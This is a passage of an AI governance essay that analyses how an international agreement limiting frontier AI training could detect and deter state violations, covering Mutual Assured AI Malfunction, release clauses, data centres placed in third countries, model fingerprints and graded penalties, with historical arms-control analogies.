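The payoffs in Gan's model of a pause give a rough idea of how sure B should be that A is cheating before B restarts. A joint pause is worth 2.5 to B, a race is worth 1.0, and waiting while A advances is worth 0.6. If B's restart always leads to a race, B does better by waiting unless it is at least 79% sure that A is cheating, and a single alarm makes it only 25% sure.

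A second, independent check with the same error rates would confirm about 13 of the 16 real alarms but only two or three of the 49 false ones. B could then be about 84% sure that a confirmed alarm was real, which by Gan's figures is enough to justify a restart. The second check would miss about three real runs but prevent more than 46 mistaken responses.

The checks have to be independent. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials relied heavily on one informant, code-named Curveball, for their claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. He later admitted he had made the story up. Several reports that repeat one source are no better than one report, whereas an inspector who visits the site can provide new evidence.

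### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed using the threat of sabotage as a deterrent. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might secretly interfere with training or, at the extreme, attack data centres. The three think such projects are relatively easy to sabotage, so they argue that MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers.

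MAIM is more sensitive to timing than nuclear deterrence. A submarine can retaliate after its country has suffered an attack, but sabotage under MAIM has to succeed before the violator has copied a model good enough for its purpose.

According to the online reference Longterm Wiki, researchers at MIRI, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy have criticised MAIM. They ask whether states could observe each other's projects, where the red lines would be, and whether sabotage would escalate.

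The critic of the AI Futures Project makes a similar point about observation. Radar can warn each nuclear power of incoming missiles, and each knows that the other has this warning. In AI, the closest equivalent would be a divided panel of experts concluding that something dangerous might be happening. Governments would also suspect that a rival might use the threat for other reasons, for example because its economy depended less on AI chips.

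Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect spies to uncover dangerous projects, and they also recommend inspections. This is a reasonable plan for detecting a project with thousands of employees and an enormous data centre, but it is much less convincing for a small team that finds a better training method.

Red lines are hard to draw because a bid for dominance has no obvious starting point. A government could make a series of small improvements, none of which seems worth a confrontation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat AI research carried out entirely by AI as especially destabilising, and want states to distinguish it from ordinary uses of AI. But outsiders can't easily tell how much of a laboratory's research is automated. Anthropic's figures, for instance, are public because the company chose to release them.

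An attack on a nuclear power's data centre could escalate into war. Even covert sabotage is risky, because training runs sometimes fail on their own and a state might blame a rival for a hardware fault. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states make clear beforehand how they would escalate, and that they build data centres far from cities. Plan A goes further and would put them in third countries. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with the AI Futures Project's Daniel Kokotajlo, argues that a rival could then destroy the data centres without bloodshed or a world war.

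Supporters also argue that MAIM could provide a basis for cooperation and verification, according to Longterm Wiki. This is probably the best argument for MAIM. An agreement would add much of what MAIM lacks, including a numerical limit on training and a list of declared chips. Without an agreement, sabotage mainly threatens projects that rivals can see, which gives governments a reason to hide their work and finish quickly.

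### Acting quickly without attacking in haste

Agreeing on responses in advance would save B the most time, because B would otherwise have to decide what to do during a crisis. But making every response automatic would also speed up mistaken responses. If three-quarters of alarms are false, the immediate responses should be ones an innocent country can easily bear.

Switching off chips meets this test. If Anyone Builds It proposes a treaty that would require owners to power down declared chips whenever inspectors couldn't be sure what the chips were doing, even without proof of a violation. At a typical 2025 rental price of about $2 per chip per hour, shutting down 500,000 H100s for a week would cost the owner roughly $170 million, which is a lot for the owner but far less than a war would cost.

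Challenge inspections should also go ahead unless a large majority of the council objects, as they do for chemical weapons. An inspection causes an innocent government some embarrassment and loss of secrecy, but it gives B the second check it needs. Sanctions could follow within days if A refused entry, and end once inspectors had cleared the site. This would give A a clear way to end the pressure, which is much harder to arrange once a finished model exists.

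Force is different because nobody can undo a mistaken air strike. It should require evidence from at least two independent sources, and a government should decide each time whether to use it. A refusal to admit inspectors should count as evidence but not proof, since Iraq kept them out of sensitive sites when it had no active programme to hide. These conditions might delay B by a few days, and they would rule out the automatic bombing that Forethought suggests.

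The faster terms still depend on A's cooperation. If A is a great power, nobody can make it switch off its chips or open a gate, and B may have to choose between attacking, restarting its own programme and doing nothing. A power cut also can't stop work at a hidden site or remove a checkpoint that A copied the day before.

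## Removing the gain from a finished violation

Even when nobody can remove a model that A has copied, the other parties may be able to make it less valuable. In the earlier calculation, A continued its prohibited run because the gain from finishing was much larger than the penalties. The table starts from the same invented numbers: a gain of 10, a penalty of 4 for a finished run, and a penalty of 3 if B catches A before it finishes. Each later row changes one of these three numbers, and stopping is worth zero throughout.

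| Terms | Value of continuing at a 50% chance of getting caught | Value at a 10% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original numbers | +1.5 | +5.1 |
| Penalty for an unfinished run doubled to 6 | 0 | +4.8 |
| Penalty for a finished run doubled to 8 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Gain cut from 10 to 3 | −2.0 | −1.2 |

Doubling the penalty for an unfinished run makes little difference near the end, because by then A hardly expects to get caught. Doubling the penalty for a finished run does more, but A still continues. If the gain falls to 3, A does better to stop even at the last moment, because finishing would bring a penalty of 4.

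The weights will still exist after the violation, so the way to reduce the gain is to make them less valuable to the violator. A model's value to its owner depends on how far behind everyone else is, how many chips the owner can run it on, and whether other governments eventually tolerate it. An agreement could affect all three.

### Letting the others catch up

A release clause would free the other parties from the limit once one of them had broken it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a serious breach can already entitle the injured parties to suspend a treaty, but they have to give three months' notice except in urgent cases. A release clause would let the others exceed the limit immediately after an announcement like A's.

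This could shorten A's lead considerably. Suppose A has used 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the permitted computation. In the earlier example, states that kept to the cap needed about four years to match the result. If B is free to copy A, it can complete a run of that size in 29 days on 100,000 H100s, or in about six days on 500,000. If B needs two months to prepare, A's lead shrinks to about three months.

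The two-month figure holds only if B has kept a team together and its software up to date. The United States learned the value of such readiness in 1961. The United States and the Soviet Union had refrained from nuclear testing since late 1958, without a treaty or inspections. At the end of August 1961, Moscow announced that it would resume, then carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, which must have taken long preparation. The Americans tested underground within two weeks but needed nearly eight months to restart tests in the atmosphere.

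When the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty against atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963, the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it on condition that the United States stayed ready to resume testing. The country kept test facilities on Johnston Island in the Pacific for years afterwards. An AI equivalent would be a standing team that rehearses large training runs without carrying them out. MIRI's draft would leave B its chips, but the limits on research might leave it with few people who have kept up the skills to use them.

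The strongest objection to a release clause is that it restores the race the agreement was meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves. A government that joined because it feared superintelligence would dislike both options, and Gan's model suggests that if it feared a race enough, its threat to restart one wouldn't be believable.

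Readiness also makes cheating easier. If B can begin a large run within two months of A's breach, it can begin one just as fast when A has complied. A would see B's standing team and might reasonably want its own, and both sides would then have less warning of a violation.

Raising the limit after a violation, instead of abolishing it, might avoid an all-out race. In 1936 Britain, France and the United States agreed not to build battleships above 35,000 tons, but a clause let them build bigger ones if another country did. Japan had walked out of the talks, and in 1938 it refused to say what it was building. The three governments then raised their limit to 45,000 tons. An AI agreement could likewise raise the cap to the size of A's training run and keep the inspections.

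However, the battleship that Japan was building, the *Yamato*, came to about 64,000 tons. A limited release works only if the others know how large the violation was, and A might understate the size of its run or have unpublished methods that get more capability from the same computation. If A's model was also speeding up its research, even a three-month lead could be too long.

### Making the model hard to use

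A finished model can't do much work without many chips. If one H100-equivalent ran roughly one AI researcher, which is only an order-of-magnitude guess, 16 chips would give A a small team. A hidden site with 100,000 chips would give it more researchers than the thousands or tens of thousands of people MIRI estimates can now do this work. Denying A the use of large data centres would therefore remove most of the gain, unless A also had a large hidden site.

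To do this, inspectors would have to know which models were running in the declared data centres. Much of the proposed monitoring is designed to detect training, so it could miss a finished model. For example, Scher and Thiergart describe limiting the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. Each group could still run a model that answers users' questions, but the groups couldn't exchange data fast enough to train a large model together. This would make it harder for A to train a successor, but A could still run the model it already had.

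Scher and Thiergart also discuss trusted execution environments, which are protected parts of a chip that run only code both sides have approved. They suggest using these environments to confirm that the model a developer submits for testing is the one it uses. The same method could check every model in a declared data centre against a list of permitted ones. Scher and Thiergart warn, however, that existing chips may not be secure enough to stop a determined state, and that most of the methods they survey need years of development.

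In a reply to a comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the Plan A team says monitoring would also stop a secret team from using legal AI systems for its research. The team member adds that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal.

Other states could also refuse to supply state A with new chips. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow only parties to own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. States could also refuse to buy services that depend on a prohibited model.

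India's experience suggests that such a policy can remove some of the gain but not all of it. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed a group to control their sales, and for decades India had great difficulty buying reactors and fuel. By 2008 its nuclear power stations were running well below capacity for lack of uranium. But India still built its bombs, which needed far less uranium than the power stations.

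A prohibited AI model would probably follow the same pattern. Refusing A chips and markets would hurt its economy, but A might need only a few hidden chips to break into B's networks. The policy would also be weaker against a great power with its own chip industry. Astral Codex Ten notes that China has its own chip designers and factories, such as Huawei and SMIC, and the United States has even more.

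Another objection is that if most work eventually passes through AI systems, a government that can check every use of AI can watch almost everything its citizens do. A critic of the AI Futures Project calculates that Plan A would reserve the equivalent of 100,000 H100s worldwide for services that guarantee not to store users' data. Another 100 million would offer a weaker guarantee, and the remaining capacity, up to 100 billion, would offer none.

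One of the plan's authors replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share. That may be true, but A could try to hide its model among the private services, so more privacy for users makes it harder to stop A from using the model. Checks that reveal only which model is running, not what people ask it, would ease this conflict, but they depend on the secure chips that nobody has built yet.

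### Data centres that a rival can destroy

The AI Futures Project worries less about a hidden project than about the deal collapsing. In its reply on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, it puts the chance that the deal dissolves or badly degrades before 2040 at about 50%, compared with around 10% for a successful covert project. The history of arms control partly supports this pessimism. Astral Codex Ten points out that the treaties limiting American and Russian strategic weapons lasted for decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the Iran nuclear deal lasted barely two years.

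Plan A is meant to reduce the gain from a collapse of the deal. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo says that if racing resumes, things should return roughly to where they were before the deal, without the computing power built since. New data centres would therefore go where a rival could destroy them or switch them off.

The choice of Mongolia for the American data centres makes sense because the United States couldn't realistically defend them from China. But it could wreck them before leaving, so China couldn't expect to capture the chips. The same logic applies to China's data centres in Canada. Each side would also keep some computing power at home in "cold storage", out of the other's reach, so that it would still have some if the deal broke down.

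The closest precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. It limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile-defence sites each, and later to one, so that neither could hope to survive a nuclear war. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that exposed data centres would have the same calming effect. Nuclear deterrence works because each country has weapons that would survive an attack, so neither needs to act quickly, but the data centres in Plan A couldn't survive one. In a crisis, each government might want to get as much use as it could out of its chips before losing them, and a false alarm could lead to their immediate destruction. Friedman also expects attempts to seize or sabotage the data centres.

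Forethought thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons is discouraging for another reason. Fear of retaliation stops the United States from attacking Russia, but under Plan A it would deter China from punishing an American breach. Pressure from industry would be intense, and Forethought notes that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against controls on its exports.

The cold-storage arrangement gives the two sides unequal reasons to keep the deal. According to Forethought, in 2040 the United States would have 35% of the world's computing power, China 20% and other countries 45%. They would own 80%, 8% and 12% of the chips in cold storage, matching their shares from before the deal. If both governments destroyed each other's exposed data centres, the American advantage over China would rise from less than 2:1 to 10:1.

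An American president who cared most about staying ahead of China might therefore see some benefit in wrecking the deal, and China would have a good reason not to respond to an American breach. The critic of the AI Futures Project feared the opposite, that China might gain because it depends less on AI chips. These views can't both be right about who would gain, but either way the threat could serve purposes unrelated to stopping dangerous AI.

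The arrangement is harder with a third power. Forethought asks where Europe's data centres would go if Europe caught up. If some were near the United States and some near China, neither country could stop Europe alone, and Europe and China could cheat together. Friedman adds that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, though they are sovereign countries with their own interests.

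Some of these risks have partial remedies. Forethought suggests that no country should have military forces near its own data centres abroad, so that it couldn't defend them after cheating. Friedman would rather start with limited inspections, reversible concessions and outside mediation of disputes. These steps would be safer but would do less to reduce the gain from a breakout.

Even if everything worked, exposed data centres would only partly solve the problem of a finished model. A would lose most of its newest chips but keep the model's weights and the chips in cold storage. In the United States' case, the stored chips would provide a great deal of computing power. The threat is therefore more useful against a government that still needs its new data centres to finish a model than against one that has already finished.

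### Refusing to accept the result

A violator may hope that others will eventually treat its gain as normal. In January 1932, after the Japanese army had seized most of Manchuria from China, the American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, announced that the United States would not recognise any arrangement made in breach of the 1928 pact renouncing war. This became known as the Stimson doctrine, and members of the League of Nations soon adopted a similar policy.

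The doctrine did not return Manchuria to China. Japan created a puppet state there, which several governments recognised, and controlled it until 1945. Non-recognition did more for Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which the Soviet Union annexed in 1940. The United States refused to accept the annexation, and the three countries kept diplomatic missions there for half a century. When Soviet power collapsed in 1991, they could reclaim their independence as existing states. The policy had preserved their legal claim but had done little to shorten the occupation.

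For AI, non-recognition would mean that A gained no new rights by finishing, such as a higher cap than everyone else or a larger say in running the agreement. A violator could gain a larger say under MIRI's draft, because Scher and colleagues expect that its council might later admit more states with significant power or leverage over AI development. A state that secretly trained a powerful model would gain such leverage, so an agreement should say that a violation can never support a claim to council membership.

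The obvious weakness is that A could use its model for research or espionage whether or not other governments recognised its right to have one. Governments also change their minds. From 2006 the United Nations Security Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, but the 2015 deal let it continue at a low level. By then Iran had thousands of centrifuges, and the negotiators could no longer realistically expect it to give them all up.

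A time limit on enforcement would give a violator a date to wait for. Under English planning law, for example, local councils generally used to have four years to act after someone completed a building without permission. After that, the building was immune from enforcement. In the earlier example of a man who returns from holiday to find his neighbour's garage on his land, a similar rule would let the garage stay if he came home too late.

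Two men tried to use the rule by hiding their homes. Robert Fidler, a farmer in Surrey, built a mock-Tudor castle behind a wall of hay bales and lived there for four years before taking the bales down. Alan Beesley had permission for a barn in Hertfordshire but built a house that looked like a barn from outside. A planning inspector and, in 2010, the Court of Appeal accepted that Beesley's house had become immune from enforcement.

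The courts and Parliament then closed most of the loophole. Fidler lost because a judge accepted that taking down the bales was part of the building work, so the four years had not begun. The Supreme Court ruled against Beesley in 2011, partly because he should not profit from his deception. In the same year Parliament allowed councils to act against deliberately concealed work after the deadline. Once they have enough evidence of it, they can ask a magistrates' court for an extra year. In 2024 the ordinary limit in England rose to ten years.

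An AI agreement should avoid such deadlines, or at least start them when a violation is discovered instead of when it is completed. The Iran deal had a similar weakness. The power to restore United Nations sanctions was due to lapse in October 2025, and European governments used it only weeks before then.

Permanent penalties give A no reason to concede anything. Since nobody can verify that A has deleted its model, the others might offer to ease the penalties in return for steps they can check, such as handing over chips and admitting inspectors. This would give A some reason to cooperate without treating its violation as legal.

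### The rush before a ban begins

A ban that exempts whatever already exists gives people a reason to finish before it takes effect. The best evidence comes from fishing. In 2015 the Pacific nation of Kiribati closed a huge area around the Phoenix Islands to commercial fishing, more than a year after the plan became widely known. *The blue paradox* (McDermott, Meng and colleagues, 2019) used satellite tracking to compare fishing there with fishing in a similar area that stayed open.

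One study found that fishing in the Phoenix Islands more than doubled once fishers could expect the area to be closed. The extra fishing equaled about a year and a half of the fishing the ban would later prevent, so the ban's first year and a half only offset that increase. The case is only a loose guide to AI, since fishers compete for a stock that runs out, but the incentive to act before a known date is similar.

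Governments have behaved the same way before arms-control measures. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend nuclear testing from the end of October if the Soviet Union did too. In the seven weeks before that date, the United States carried out 37 tests in Nevada, some with little or no explosive yield.

MIRI's draft agreement would similarly tempt developers who saw it coming to finish the largest models they could, because people could keep using models trained before it took effect. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that were already above the draft's limit in mid-2025. Many have published weights, so nobody could realistically stop people from using them. For models trained before the agreement, the draft limits only further training, to 10^23 FLOP.

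The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty solved this problem by setting a cutoff date in the past. It reserves nuclear-weapon-state status for countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature. The five countries that qualified had all tested by 1964, and no other country could qualify by rushing to test.

India tested its first nuclear device in 1974 and still isn't recognized as a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has gained many of the benefits of that status. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its controls because the United States wanted India as a partner. A cut-off date can remove the reward for rushing to meet a deadline, but it can't prevent powerful countries from making exceptions later.

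An AI agreement could set its cutoff at the date when negotiations became public, or earlier, and require developers to stop using any larger model they finished after that date. The strongest objection is that this would punish people for work that was legal when they did it. A country that had just spent tens of billions of dollars on a model might refuse to sign. The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided that problem by letting the existing nuclear powers keep their bombs.

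A cut-off also works only if inspectors can tell when a model was finished. In the 120 days that MIRI's draft allows for moving chips into declared sites, 500,000 H100s could complete four runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, one after another, and A could claim that it had finished all the models beforehand.

One answer would be for each party to register digital fingerprints of all its large models on the day the agreement took effect. The fingerprint is a short code that software computes from a model's weights. It changes completely if anyone alters a single weight, and it reveals nothing about the model itself. A couldn't register a model it hadn't trained yet, because nobody can predict the code before the weights exist. If an unregistered model turned up later, A would have to explain it.

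The end of an agreement can also cause a rush. Finke points out that developers can spend an agreement's last months preparing to expand if they are confident it won't be renewed. When the expiry date is set years ahead, all developers have the same starting time, and each has a reason to start slightly early.

### Penalties that leave a reason to stop

The remedies so far lower the gain from finishing. Each further step should also bring a larger penalty than the last. The economist George Stigler called this marginal deterrence in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970). He argued that a thief who will lose a hand for stealing five dollars may as well steal five thousand.

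A corporate merger shows what can happen when the penalty is too small and too predictable. In 2020 the American gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed to buy GRAIL, which develops blood tests for cancer, for about $8 billion. The European Commission opened a review, which companies normally have to let finish before they complete a deal. Illumina completed the purchase during the review, in August 2021, saying the agreement would otherwise expire before the Commission decided.

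The Commission prohibited the merger in 2022 and fined Illumina €432 million the following year, the legal maximum. It said that Illumina had weighed the likely fine against the fee it would owe GRAIL if the deal fell through, and had considered the profits it might make even if it later had to sell GRAIL. A state planning a prohibited run could make the same comparison if it knew that the penalties for finishing were capped.

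In September 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission had never had the authority to review the merger, and the Commission withdrew its decisions, including the fine. By then Illumina had separated from GRAIL, after losing much of its case in the American courts, and had written off billions of dollars of GRAIL's value.

Illumina was right about European law, which makes it a poor example of a violator. The case is still useful because Illumina acted before the courts had settled the question. A state that believed an AI agreement didn't cover its training run would also have a reason to finish first and argue afterwards. A quick ruling before the run began would remove that reason. The comparison doesn't extend to the remedy, because Illumina could give up GRAIL in a way everyone could see, which A couldn't do with its model.

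A schedule for AI might look like this, again with invented numbers on the same scale as before:

| Furthest step that A has taken | Penalty if A stops and reports it | Penalty if others find out first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hiding chips | 0 | 1 |
| Starting a prohibited run | 0.5 | 3 |
| Finishing the model | 2 | 4 |
| Using the model on a large scale | 4 | 8 |

The penalties rise at each step, so A always has more to lose by continuing. If hiding chips carried a penalty of 4 as well, a state that had already hidden them would risk no further penalty by training a model. A always does better to report itself than to wait to be caught, though confessing after large-scale use carries the same penalty as getting caught with an unused model.

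Lower penalties for self-reporting matter most near the end of a run. Suppose, as before, that A expects to lose 1 if it abandons the run, because B might find out later. With the gain cut to 3 and almost no chance of getting caught, finishing is also worth about −1, so A has no reason to stop. If A could report the run and lose only 0.5, stopping would again be the better choice.

Competition law has used this idea with some success. Since 1993 the United States Department of Justice has automatically spared from prosecution the first member of a price-fixing cartel that confesses before an investigation begins. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month, partly because each member fears that another will confess first. A state has no partners in a covert project, but it has employees, and good protection for whistleblowers could give its leaders a similar reason to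 confess quickly.

The main objection to leniency is that it makes starting a prohibited run less risky. A could begin one, see how it went, and confess if the results were disappointing, while keeping what it had learned and perhaps a secret copy of the latest checkpoint. To limit this, the agreement could offer leniency only once, only before anyone else had raised a suspicion, and only if A handed over the chips and let inspectors question its engineers. MIRI's draft requires a party that discovers an illegal run in its territory to report and halt it, but the article on training offers nothing in return.

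Governments have sometimes confessed to nuclear violations. In 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium four years earlier. The agency's board expressed serious concern but did not refer the country to the Security Council. Iran, which the board did refer in 2006, complained of a double standard. The different treatment was reasonable because Iran's programme was far larger and most of it had become known without a confession. But it would have been easier to defend if the rules had provided for it beforehand.

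Libya's experience suggests the opposite. In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi announced that he would give up his secret nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and the United States soon lifted most of its sanctions. In 2011, NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow him. North Korea said at the time that Libya had made a mistake by disarming. Leaders deciding whether to admit to a covert AI project would probably remember Gaddafi's overthrow, even though his confession was not the reason NATO attacked. To confess, they would need to believe that the promise of leniency would hold years later, when they no longer had anything to bargain with.
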